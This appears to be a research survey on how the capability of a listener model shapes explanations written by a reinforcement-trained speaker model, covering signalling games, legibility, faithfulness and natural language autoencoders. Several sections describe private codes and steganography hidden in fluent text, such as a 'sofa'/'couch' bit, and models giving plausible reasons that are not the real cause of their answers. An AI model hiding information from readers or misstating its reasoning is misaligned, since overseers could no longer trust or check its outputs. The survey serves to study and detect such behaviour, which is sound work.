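# How the capability of the listener shapes what an explaining model says

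## Speaker, listener and reward

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers can train such a model to explain how to solve a problem, why another model gave a certain answer, or what a list of numbers inside a neural network stands for. Scoring these explanations is difficult because there is seldom a reference explanation to compare them with, and human readers are slow and expensive. One alternative is to give the explanation to a second model, have that model attempt a task using it, and reward the first model when the second succeeds. An explanation that satisfies a specialist may confuse a novice, and much the same is true of models, so the choice of the second model affects what the first one learns to write.

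### The arrangement

A *speaker* sees some input x and writes a message m. A *listener* receives m and acts on it, and the speaker's reward depends on how well the listener does. The simplest version is a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, 2019) built one from two small neural networks. The speaker received one of 1,000 items and sent a string of at most 30 symbols, and both networks earned a reward if the listener named the right item. The symbols had no meaning at first, so the networks had to develop a shared code.

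A language model already knows English when it starts learning to explain, and its listener may have any of three jobs. A *reconstructor* must recover the speaker's input from the message alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one to rebuild an *activation*, the list of numbers that represents a text partway through a model's processing, from a description in English. A *simulator* must predict how the explained model will answer another input. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's written reasoning when it lets a simulator make that prediction. A *verifier* must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as in the school mathematics experiments in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*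 (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A *judge* has a related job, which is to read arguments for rival answers and pick one.

An explanation can be useful even when it makes the model look bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but a reader who knows it can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse.

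Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train the speaker on the listener's success. The speaker writes several messages, the listener acts on each, and the training procedure adjusts the speaker's parameters to make high-scoring messages more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The speaker is given no correct message to imitate, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits nobody intended.

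This can carry a model a long way from the language it started with, so designers often subtract a penalty for drifting. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the speaker's present probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the starting model:

score = listener's success − β × average of log₂ [ p_now(m | x) / p_start(m | x) ]

The average is over messages that the speaker now writes, and β sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalized. The penalty is small for a message that the starting model might easily have written and large for gibberish that it would almost never have produced.

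### What the reward leaves out

No person reads m when that score is computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, and in some of their early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar decline when they rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer, with no listener reading the text. The model's solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and became largely unintelligible late in training, despite a small KL penalty throughout. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's. Unreadable text therefore doesn't prove that a capable listener was involved.

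*Legibility* means how well a named reader can follow an explanation and spot its errors within a stated time. The definition has to name the reader because researchers have used the word for different measurements. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists studies that test whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether an AI judge finds meaningless text in it. An explanation might pass one of these tests and fail another.

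*Faithfulness* is a separate property, which is how accurately an explanation describes the cause of the model's output or the contents of its internal state. The activation descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are easy to read, but one may include a reference to a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. A model may also give plausible reasons for an answer it actually took from a hint planted in the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Hase and Potts aim their training at this gap between plausible and true explanations. A message can also fail in the opposite way, by carrying accurate information in a form that only one listener can decode.

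### What makes a listener capable

A listener's capability includes its knowledge, its ability to draw inferences, and its familiarity with a particular speaker's habits. These have different effects on what the speaker can get away with, so a single scale from weak to strong is not enough to describe a listener.

Knowledge here means the information a listener has before the message arrives. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) mentions doctors, who converse fluently in terms that mean nothing to their patients. A patient may reason as well as the doctor and still not understand the conversation.

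Inference is what the listener can work out from the message together with what it already has. A reader who can supply three missing lines of algebra needs only the fourth. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a listener can do for itself. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised its answer. Opus's whole message was therefore ten yes-or-no answers. Among school mathematics problems that Haiku had missed and Opus could solve, Haiku now got 23% right. It got 19% when it answered its own questions, so much of the success came from Haiku reconsidering its own attempt. On geometry problems the figures were 37% with Opus and 28% without, and on algebra Opus's answers made no improvement.

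Rewarding the speaker for the listener's success also credits the speaker with such second thoughts unless their effect is subtracted. Hase and Potts do this by running their simulator with and without the model's reasoning and giving weight to the difference.

Familiarity is the listener's knowledge of how a particular speaker talks. Psychologists study it with repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same few figures to a partner over and over. Hawkins and colleagues describe how a speaker typically begins with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and within three to six repetitions says only "martini". People who overhear only the late rounds often cannot follow. With a new partner, the speaker goes back to the long description.

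Knowledge and inference allow a *terse cue*, a short message that works because the listener supplies the missing content. Any other listener with the same knowledge and reasoning ability could use it. Familiarity allows a *private code*, wording that depends on a convention one speaker-listener pair has learned, whatever the words ordinarily mean. "Martini" falls somewhere between the two, since a stranger looking at the figures might guess what it refers to.

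A speaker and listener can develop a private code that looks like ordinary language. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) uses the term *pragmatic drift* for a growing difference between the interpretation a speaker relies on and the one a person would give. In one of its experiments, the speaker chose among captions that already belonged to the target image, so every message was fluent English and true of the picture. The listener that had trained with the speaker picked out the image successfully, but human listeners did significantly worse with the same captions.

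A KL penalty discourages such a code but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the starting model would write "sofa" or "couch" with equal probability. A speaker could learn to write "sofa" when the owner is at home and "couch" when the owner is out. Each choice doubles the probability of the word used, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or one bit, per description, and the penalty is β. If the listener's success adds more than β to the reward, the speaker gains by using the code, and a person reading the descriptions would see only an ordinary word for a piece of furniture.

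### Counting the bits

Information theory measures how much the listener's prior knowledge can shorten a message. If the listener assigns probability p to the true content, an ideal code needs about −log₂ p bits to convey it. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Take a chatbot that has refused to provide a recipe for bath bombs, and a speaker that must convey why. One listener has the request in front of it and has narrowed the cause to two equally likely candidates, the word "bomb" and the list of chemicals. The true cause is the word, so p = 1/2 and −log₂(1/2) = 1. The speaker can write:

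> The word.

Another listener has not seen the request and regards 1,024 causes as equally likely. Now −log₂(1/1024) = 10, because it takes ten halvings to bring 1,024 possibilities down to one. The message has to do more of the work:

> The model refused because the request contained the word "bomb", though the user only wanted something to drop in a bath.

A person who read the shorter message without the request would not understand it, because it is a terse cue that depends on the request.

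The bit count sets a minimum length but leaves the wording open. The long sentence above uses far more than ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit, carries up to about 17 bits, so a single token could distinguish all 1,024 causes. If the speaker and the second listener had agreed on a numbered list beforehand, "walrus" could stand for the offending word, and a listener with no knowledge of the case would also need only one word. The listener's ignorance means that the speaker must convey ten bits, but it does not by itself guarantee a full explanation.

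The average number of bits the listener needs is the *cross-entropy*, the mean of −log₂ q(x), where q(x) is the probability the listener gives to the true content x. General ability reduces this number only to the extent that it raises q(x). A well-read listener that confidently expects the wrong cause, and gives the true one a probability of one in a million, needs about twenty bits, twice as many as the listener with no idea.

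All this assumes that the speaker can tell what the listener expects. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, calculated how many extra bits communication can require when the speaker cannot. Suppose the two parties' probabilities for any message differ by a factor of up to α in either direction, and the speaker knows α but not the listener's actual probabilities. Communication without errors can then require about 2 log₂ α bits beyond the ordinary minimum, ignoring smaller terms, so every doubling of α adds about two bits. Tolerating a failure rate of ε reduces the extra to about log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) bits. A speaker trained against one fixed partner can avoid much of this extra length, because trial and error reveals what that partner expects. A writer addressing strangers needs the extra length, which probably accounts for some of what looks like padding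 in clear prose.

### Permission and pressure

A strong listener makes a short message sufficient, but the speaker may not send one unless training favours brevity. In the signalling game of Chaabouni and colleagues, with an alphabet of 40 symbols, successful pairs identified more than 99% of the items. Their messages averaged 29.4 symbols out of a possible 30, while an optimal code would have averaged 2.3. The longest messages were for the most common items. Training did not penalise length, and even untrained listener networks distinguished long messages more easily than short ones. Adding a length penalty reduced the average to 7.2. *LazImpa* (2020) likewise reports an efficient code only after constraining both networks, making the speaker "lazy" and the listener "impatient".

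Large language models likewise show no tendency to keep messages short. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) reports that they identify what other speakers are describing about as well as people do, but keep giving the same partner long descriptions. Training on examples in which people shorten their references cut the models' message length by up to 26% over a game.

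The clearest comparison of these rewards is in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which trained speakers to describe photographs to a partner over repeated rounds. Rewarding only the listener's success made messages 7% longer over a game. When only brevity was rewarded, a test listener's accuracy was close to chance. Rewarding both shortened messages by 41%, while human partners' accuracy rose and they responded faster than they did to the speaker trained on success alone. Short messages can therefore be easy to understand, at least for people who have played from the first round. Someone who joined in the last round might have done worse, as the overhearers of "martini" did.

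The reward pushes the speaker towards unusual wording whenever odd phrasing works better on the listener, even without a length penalty. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that agents which had first learned natural language could depart from it radically when the reward depended only on success at the task. They got the best results by adding two constraints, one that kept messages probable as English and one that tied their words to images. With constraints like these, a speaker trained with a strong listener may keep writing much as it did before.

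### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that strong listeners allow unreadable messages. It predicts that if a designer strengthens the listener and keeps the reward, length limit and KL penalty the same, people will find the speaker's messages harder to follow. It would count against the hypothesis if readability stayed the same across listeners of different strength, or if it fell just as fast with a weak listener or with no listener, as in the correctness-only training of Kirchner and colleagues. Shorter messages alone would not be enough to support it. If readability falls only when the two models have adapted to each other, the cause is their familiarity rather than the listener's knowledge and reasoning.

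The other hypothesis concerns weak listeners and has a hopeful and a gloomy version. In the hopeful version, a weak listener cannot fill gaps, so the speaker must write the steps out, and people benefit from the same steps. Some indirect evidence supports the idea that capable models leave out what weaker readers need. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models partial reasoning from twelve larger ones and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The more accurate the larger model, the less its reasoning tended to help (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate of the twelve ranked eleventh in how much it helped. However, the third most accurate helped most. The study also did not train any of the twelve to suit a listener, so it shows a need that such training might meet, but not that it would.

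The hopeful version also assumes that a person is like a small model, but a person may lack knowledge that a small model has and still reason far better. It would fail if weak listeners led speakers to write longer or simpler text that people checked no better, or text that exploited the listener's mistakes. On the gloomy version, a speaker gets no reward for content its listener cannot use, so a weak listener only makes explanations less substantial. A single well-measured case in which people caught more errors, with only a modest loss in the speaker's accuracy, would refute that. Each version may hold over part of the range of listener capability, since Kirchner and colleagues got poor legibility both from their smallest verifier and from one as large as the model it was checking.

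## Deciding whether the listener learns along with the speaker

A designer has to decide whether the listener will keep learning before choosing how strong it should be. A fixed listener keeps the same parameters throughout training, so only the speaker adapts. A co-trained listener also changes, and can come to understand messages that meant nothing to it at the start. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from studies published between 2019 and 2023 in which neural networks play games with each other. The networks are tiny by present standards, but they train quickly enough for a researcher to run hundreds of pairs, change one thing at a time and read the entire language that results.

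### One round of a Lewis game

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, had two neural networks, a speaker and a listener, play a small version of Lewis's signalling game. The game has 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The speaker receives one object, say a red circle, as a list of twelve numbers in which the entries for "red" and "circle" are 1 and the rest are 0. It then sends a message of two letters from an alphabet of eight, such as "cc", so there are 64 possible messages. The listener receives the message along with five objects, the red circle and four others picked at random, and chooses one. If it chooses the red circle, both networks get a reward r of 1. Otherwise r is 0.

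At first both networks are guessing, and the listener is right about one time in five. The training procedure then adjusts each network's parameters in proportion to

speaker: r × ∇ log P(send "cc" | red circle)

listener: r × ∇ log P(choose red circle | "cc", the five objects)

where ∇ gives the direction that raises the probability fastest. After a lucky success, the speaker becomes more likely to send "cc" for a red circle, and the listener becomes more likely to choose a red circle when it receives "cc". After a failure these terms are zero. A small bonus for varied choices keeps both networks from settling too early. With a fixed listener, only the speaker's update takes place. Li and Bowling updated both, and after about 6,000 updates on batches of 100 games their pairs usually succeeded.

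The reward doesn't depend on which message stands for which object. There are 64!/32!, or about 5 × 10⁵³, ways to give each of the 32 objects its own message, and a pair that agreed on any of them could earn the full reward. Only about 135 million of these use one position for colour and the other for shape, with one letter for each value. One of Li and Bowling's pairs came close to such a code, with "cc" for a red circle, "cg" for a red square and "cd" for a red star.

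This kind of code is *compositional*: parts of a message stand for parts of what it describes. Someone who knew the letters for "red" and "star" could work out "cd" without having seen it before. Compositional codes are about as close to readable as these invented languages get, so researchers often judge the languages by how compositional they are. The usual measure is *topographic similarity*, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. It is 1 for a perfectly compositional code in this game.

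### A listener that never changes

Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* that a fixed listener can do a poor job of keeping the speaker's language close to English, even when it already understands English. They first trained listeners to pick one image out of three from accurate captions such as "blue circle". They then froze one listener and trained a speaker to make it choose the right image.

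When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens that occur in the captions, it succeeded 90% of the time on new images with its training listener and 80% with a listener it had not trained with. When the speaker and listener had the 51,000-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, the speaker succeeded on 94% of new images with its training listener but only 36% with an unfamiliar one, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. With this larger vocabulary, only 1% of the speaker's tokens appeared in the captions.

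So a private code can develop even when only one side is learning. The frozen listener had never encountered most of these tokens, but it still picked one image with great confidence for many strings of them, and the speaker learned in training which strings worked. Each network in the study's larger pool of listeners was at least 92% accurate on ordinary captions. Accuracy on normal messages is therefore a poor guide to how a listener will respond to strange ones, and a designer who picks a listener by its test scores could easily miss the problem.

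To discourage messages that work for only one listener, Wang and colleagues rewarded the speaker with the average judgement of up to 30 listeners, trained on different data from different starting points. Suppose a nonsense string makes one listener certain of the target and leaves the other 29 guessing among three images. The average probability given to the target is then (1 + 29 × 1/3) / 30, or about 0.36, which is barely above chance. A phrase that identifies the target for all 30 gets a much higher reward. As the number of listeners grew, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners closed, and with 30 of them about 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the caption vocabulary. Simulating a group by randomly disabling parts of a single listener did not help, because the variants remained confident about the same nonsense.

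### Larger speakers and larger listeners

When both networks learn, their size might affect the code they settle on. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, expected a middle range to be best. Very small networks would fail at the task, very large ones would memorise a separate message for every input, and those in between would have to find the pattern. Their example has five shapes and five colours. Networks with enough memory to store 25 entries can give each combination its own five-bit message. Encoding shape and colour separately takes six bits but only ten entries.

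The main experiment used a million inputs, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The speaker sent between 19 and 25 binary digits. Twenty are enough in principle, but a code that gives each attribute its own digits needs 24, four per attribute. Resnick and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, ten times for each combination of size and message length. No speaker-listener pair solved the task with 20 digits or fewer. With 24, every size above a threshold of about 72,000 parameters could learn the task with a compositional code. Larger networks could also learn it with fewer than 24 digits, which requires a code that mixes the attributes.

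The expected upper limit did not appear. One run with 971,400 parameters did memorise its training data, scoring 100% on it and 0% on new combinations. Greater capacity made such an opaque, economical code possible, but these runs were rare even among the largest networks. The experiment kept the speaker and listener at roughly equal sizes, so it cannot show whose capacity mattered.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, varied the sizes of the speaker and listener networks separately. Two speakers and two listeners, paired at random, described objects with four attributes of four values each. Each network's internal state had between 64 and 1,024 units. Enlarging speakers and listeners together made almost no difference to the language. But when speakers were larger relative to listeners, they used fewer synonyms, agreed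 more with each other and produced more compositional messages. The ratio of speaker size to listener size had a correlation of 0.77 with consistency (using fewer synonyms), 0.49 with agreement and 0.33 with compositionality, but only 0.09 with accuracy on new objects.

The direction of the effect fits the idea that a relatively strong listener permits a messier language. But the effect disappeared when the speaker grew equally, which does not fit the simplest form of that idea, that strengthening the listener is enough by itself. The effect on compositionality was also modest.

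Learning speed may be the real cause. Larger networks learned faster. Given a trained speaker, a listener with 512 units needed about 50 batches to reach 95% accuracy, while one with 32 units needed about 250. Rita and colleagues also controlled speed by skipping some of a network's updates. Fast speakers paired with slow listeners gave the same improvements, with stronger correlations (0.97 for consistency and 0.63 for compositionality). A fast listener soon learns whatever the speaker sends, so almost any set of distinct messages earns full reward, but a slow listener barely changes between speaker updates, so the speaker has to find the few messages that already work best on it.

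If that explanation is right, co-training a powerful listener is dangerous partly because the listener adapts so readily, and a designer could update it less often instead of choosing a weaker one. Freezing it altogether brings back the problem Wang and colleagues found. The slowest listeners in Rita and colleagues' experiments still learned from one game in a hundred, which may have been enough to correct their worst mistakes.

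The design of the two networks matters as well as their size. Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023), in *Emergent Communication with Attention*, added attention, which lets a network focus on one part of its input at a time. In one of their two network designs, attention made the code more compositional only when both the speaker and the listener had it. Improving the listener may not help if the speaker cannot produce messages that make use of the improvement.

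### Why the messages ran so long

Networks trained together can understand each other and still use long messages. Chaabouni and colleagues attributed the long messages in their 1,000-item game to the listener, because untrained listeners could tell such messages apart more easily than even the words of human languages. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would, so the bias towards length came from the listener.

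*LazImpa* measured how much of these long messages the listener actually used. Replacing one symbol at a time with a random one showed that only about three in each message affected the listener's answer, and they came at the very end. The ordinary listener in this game answers only after the last symbol, so it has no use for early information. The paper's "impatient" listener makes a guess after every symbol instead, and its training loss is the average over all those guesses:

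loss = average over k of −log P(correct item | first k symbols)

The "lazy" speaker receives a penalty of accuracy⁴⁵ / 10 for each symbol. This is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and about 0.064 at 99%, roughly seventy times as much. The speaker can therefore experiment with long messages until the pair is succeeding, and only then has a strong incentive to shorten them.

With both changes, the average message length, weighted by how often each item occurs, fell to 3.8 symbols. The same average for words in four human languages is about 3.6 letters. With the lazy speaker alone, messages stayed close to the maximum length. Their useful symbols were at the end, so shortening them lowered accuracy, and lower accuracy switched off the length penalty. With the impatient listener alone, messages fell to about 20 symbols. Impatience isn't necessary for shorter messages, since Chaabouni and colleagues'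 constant length penalty had worked with an ordinary listener, but fewer of their runs succeeded once they added the penalty. How a listener reads can therefore determine whether a length penalty on the speaker works well, works poorly or has no effect.

### Bringing in new listeners

When a speaker and listener train only with each other, nothing in training pushes them to keep their language easy for others to learn. Li and Bowling tested this by training speakers either with a single listener for 300,000 updates or with 50 listeners in succession, each replaced after 6,000 updates by an untrained network. They then froze the speakers and measured how quickly 30 new listeners learned each language. Languages from speakers that had changed listeners were easier to learn and became easier as training went on, while those from speakers with a permanent listener became harder.

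They also tried groups of listeners, replacing members one by one on a staggered schedule. One might expect a varied audience to make the language clearer still. It had less effect than replacing a lone listener:

| Listeners | Success just after a replacement | Final topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One, never replaced | – | 0.51 |
| One, replaced every 6,000 updates | 20% | 0.59 |
| Two, replaced in turn | about 55% | 0.57 |
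| Ten, replaced in turn | about 82% | 0.56 |

When a speaker's only listener is replaced, reward falls to chance and the speaker starts experimenting again. When one listener in ten is replaced, the other nine still understand the existing code, so the speaker loses little by keeping it. Replacing all ten at once brought the compositionality score back to 0.59, which is still far from a perfectly compositional code. The benefit depended on the bonus for varied choices, and was too small to see when Li and Bowling halved that bonus.

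Wang and colleagues did get a large benefit from a group, probably because of how their listeners learned. Each listener had learned separately from captions before the speaker existed, so they shared few odd responses. Listeners that learn from the same speaker at the same time can all pick up the same private code. Rita and colleagues likewise found that adding speakers and listeners did not improve the language when all of them learned at the same rate. When the rates varied, going from two of each to twenty raised compositionality by 22% on average, but a group of two with a well-chosen difference in learning rates still did better.

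In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested which finished languages new listeners could learn. They froze speakers that had succeeded with their original partners and trained new listeners from scratch. Some had the same design as the original listener, some were a tenth of its size, and some had a different architecture that took in the whole message at once. The new listeners learned more compositional languages faster. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners of the original design, 0.71 for the small ones and 0.35 for those with a different architecture. Clear structure therefore helped the weaker listeners, but it helped least when the new listener had little in common with the one that had shaped the language.

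The same experiments show a weakness in a common test of communication. Many pairs could describe combinations of attributes they had never seen, with more than 98% accuracy, in codes that had almost no compositional structure. A pair's success on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that a new listener could understand the speaker, so the test needs a new listener as well as new inputs. Wang and colleagues' speaker is another example, since it scored 94% on new images with a nonsense vocabulary.

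### When the speaker already knows English

The speakers in most of these games invent a language from nothing. A speaker that begins with English can lose it, which researchers call *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task. The task does not require this loss. In the image game of *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a person who could see both images and chose the most helpful of the existing English captions led a human partner to the right image 97% of the time on difficult pairs and every time on easy ones.

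The most direct remedy is to reward messages for being probable as English. Lee and colleagues found that this mostly changes the form of the drift. Without any constraint, their agents repeated words and spread their choices too evenly over the vocabulary. With a language model scoring the messages, the agents overused common grammatical words instead, and the messages still lost their original meaning. The language model's score measures whether a sentence is likely English but not whether it fits the occasion, which their image constraint was meant to address.

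*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* tried a stricter separation. It froze a captioning model, drew 20 captions from it for each image, and trained only the component that chooses among them. The speaker therefore cannot forget how to write a caption, though pragmatic drift in its choice of captions is still possible. The paper also compared a listener trained alongside the speaker with a fixed one that had learned to respond to well-chosen human captions. The fixed listener was expected to keep the speaker closer to ordinary usage.

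Lu and colleagues applied the idea of a new learner to the speaker. They copy the current model, train the copy on the task, and then train the original to imitate a sample of the copy's messages. The next round starts with a copy of the retrained original. This reduced drift and raised task success compared with their baselines in both a Lewis game and a translation game with natural language, without a separate judge of grammar or meaning. The method probably works because regular habits are the easiest to pass on in a limited sample, much as a new listener learns a regular code sooner.

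### How far the results carry over

Two people in conversation are a co-trained pair too. In 1986, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs documented how their descriptions shrink, like the one that ended as "martini". Michael Schober and Clark followed up in 1989 by testing overhearers, who tried to arrange the figures while two other people discussed them. The overhearers did worse than the person being addressed, even when they had heard every word from the beginning. They could not interrupt to say that they were lost. An outside reader may therefore not understand a speaker's latest message even with the full history of earlier ones.

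People also face two pressures that these networks mostly lack, according to Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*. The first is limited memory. Members of a larger group cannot remember each person's peculiar usage, so they settle on something more regular, while most networks have ample capacity to memorise. The second is that people take turns as speaker and listener, which happened in only one of the 15 network experiments that Galke and colleagues tabulate. They suggest building both pressures into the networks but did not test this.

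Unlike the small networks, language models start with a human language. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, deliberately avoid language models for that reason. If an agent has never seen human text, any structure in its messages must come from the task and the environment. This also limits what such agents can teach us about explanations. They show the direction in which a reward changes a language when nothing else constrains it, but a speaker that strongly favors English and is trained with a KL penalty may change its language much less.

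Some of the findings seem to hold despite the change of scale. The language-model speakers of Vaduguru and colleagues also failed to become brief when only the listener's success counted, although a preference inside an untrained listener is unlikely to be the cause in that case. The numerical thresholds have no such support, since the limit of 72,000 parameters comes from one game and one kind of network. Compositionality is also a much weaker test for a model that writes English, because a sentence can have ordinary grammar while the choice between "sofa" and "couch" encodes hidden information.

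### Fixed, co-trained or replaced

A fixed listener makes most sense when an existing model can already do the task from plain English. It needs no further training, and because it never changes, any rise in its success must come from what the speaker writes. The speaker may still produce that rise by writing nonsense, so it is safer to use several listeners with separate training histories and to leave at least one out of the reward so that it can be used for testing.

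Some tasks practically require training the listener. For example, no off-the-shelf model can turn an English description back into another model's activation. Further training can also correct a listener that the speaker has learned to fool. The risk is that the two may resolve their misunderstandings by developing a private code, and the small-network results suggest that this is more likely when the listener learns quickly relative to the speaker. Updating the listener infrequently is an easy precaution, though none of these experiments tested it on a language model.

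Periodically replacing the listener breaks up such agreements, and some prover-verifier training does something related by retraining the verifier each round. The kind of language this encourages depends on what the new listener already knows and how long it stays. Li and Bowling's listeners began with no language and had 600,000 games in which to learn the speaker's, so the speaker's code had to be learnable but didn't have to make sense on first reading. A person reading an explanation gets no such practice. With language models, a designer could reset the listener to its pretrained state and score the speaker before the listener has had time to adapt. The speaker would then get no extra reward for wording that depended on the previous listener, though it could still exploit any mistakes that every fresh copy makes.

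## Explaining activations to a reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains one language model, the speaker, to describe another model's activations in English. The listener, which must rebuild the activations from these descriptions, has to learn along with the speaker. It starts as a copy of the model whose activations it rebuilds, so it begins with that model's knowledge. If strong, co-trained listeners lead speakers to develop private codes, NLAs are an obvious place to look for those codes.

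### The round trip

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces one activation per token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in several of these studies, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a passage can reflect the topic, the style and the model's prediction of what comes next.

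Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the system as three copies of the same model. The *target* stays frozen and supplies the activations. The *verbalizer* is the speaker, and the reconstructor is the listener. One of the examples that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give is a history of a Korean royal court that breaks off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". An NLA would handle it like this:

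1. The target reads the passage. The researchers copy out its activation h at the last token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt at a point where a word would normally go. The verbalizer never receives the passage. It writes a few short paragraphs, z, about what h contains.
3. The reconstructor reads z. It has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h. A learned linear adjustment turns its own activation at the last token of its prompt into a guess, ĥ.

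The training loss is the squared distance between the guess and the original, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A squared distance means little without something to compare it with, so the usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If guessing h̄ gave a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had a squared error of 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7.

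The reconstructor trains by ordinary supervised learning, since its correct output, h, is known. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. Both updates use the same batch of descriptions, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

Keeping the updates separate doesn't prevent a private code, because both models can still reinforce a chance association, as in the Lewis game. If the verbalizer happens to write "walrus" slightly more often for activations about Korean history, the reconstructor learns the link, and the verbalizer then earns more reward for using the word.

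The reconstructor's main strength is its knowledge. It reads the word "Joseon" through the same layers the target used to read about the Joseon dynasty, so the word probably produces activations related to the ones it has to rebuild. It is weaker at inference, because it reads the description once and cannot write out intermediate steps.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to work from only the last 12 tokens of the original passage, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. A dozen copied tokens are therefore enough for this reconstructor to recover much of the activation, though a person would learn very little about a model's internal state from "described in detail in the Annals of the Jos".

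The verbalizers mostly did not use such cues. In Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA, descriptions could run to 150 tokens and the reward did not favour short ones, yet they quoted only 2.8 consecutive tokens from the passage on average. When the verbalizer was given activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, the average rose to 11.2. The reconstructor's task had not changed, so how much the verbalizer quoted depended on the activations it received as well as on what the reconstructor could use.

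### What kept the text readable

The reward does nothing to keep the text in English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied largely on the initial training to do so. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would most need to predict the next words. For the Korean passage, Claude listed the formal tone, the account of a cabinet meeting after a series of arrests, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The researchers then taught the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to rebuild activations from the summaries.

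This *warm start* gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the pair had already reached about half of its final score using ordinary English. The early runs in which the text became garbled had no warm start. A verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word starts by writing nonsense, which the reconstructor then learns to decode.

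The warm start gives the verbalizer a writing style but doesn't make its claims true. Claude wrote the starting summaries by reading the passage and guessing what a model would make of it, without access to the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which NLAs with different starting summaries reconstructed activations about equally well, although some made much less plausible claims than others.

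A KL penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting. Bazzani and Mossing set its weight β to 0.01. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty compares the verbalizer with its own state just after the warm start. The verbalizer therefore stays close by continuing to write like Claude's summaries, and even their layout of short paragraphs with bold headings survived training.

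Finally, a description has to fit within 500 tokens, which is shorter than the passages, so the verbalizer cannot copy out everything the target read. The limit does very little to prevent private codes, because 500 tokens could carry about 8,500 bits at the earlier estimate of up to 17 bits per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably produce unreadable codes eventually, although they have not seen this in their runs with the warm start.

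### Testing for a code in the wording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the fluent text carried a code by rewriting the descriptions in ways that preserved their meaning and measuring how far FVE fell. Paraphrasing should destroy information that depends on exact wording, and shuffling the bullet points should destroy information that depends on their order. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. The researchers concluded that they had little evidence of steganography, meaning information hidden in apparently normal text.

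Two harsher rewrites reduced FVE substantially. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Both remove content, so a drop is not clear evidence of a code. But the coherence result suggests that contradictory statements, which would only confuse a person, were helping the reconstructor.

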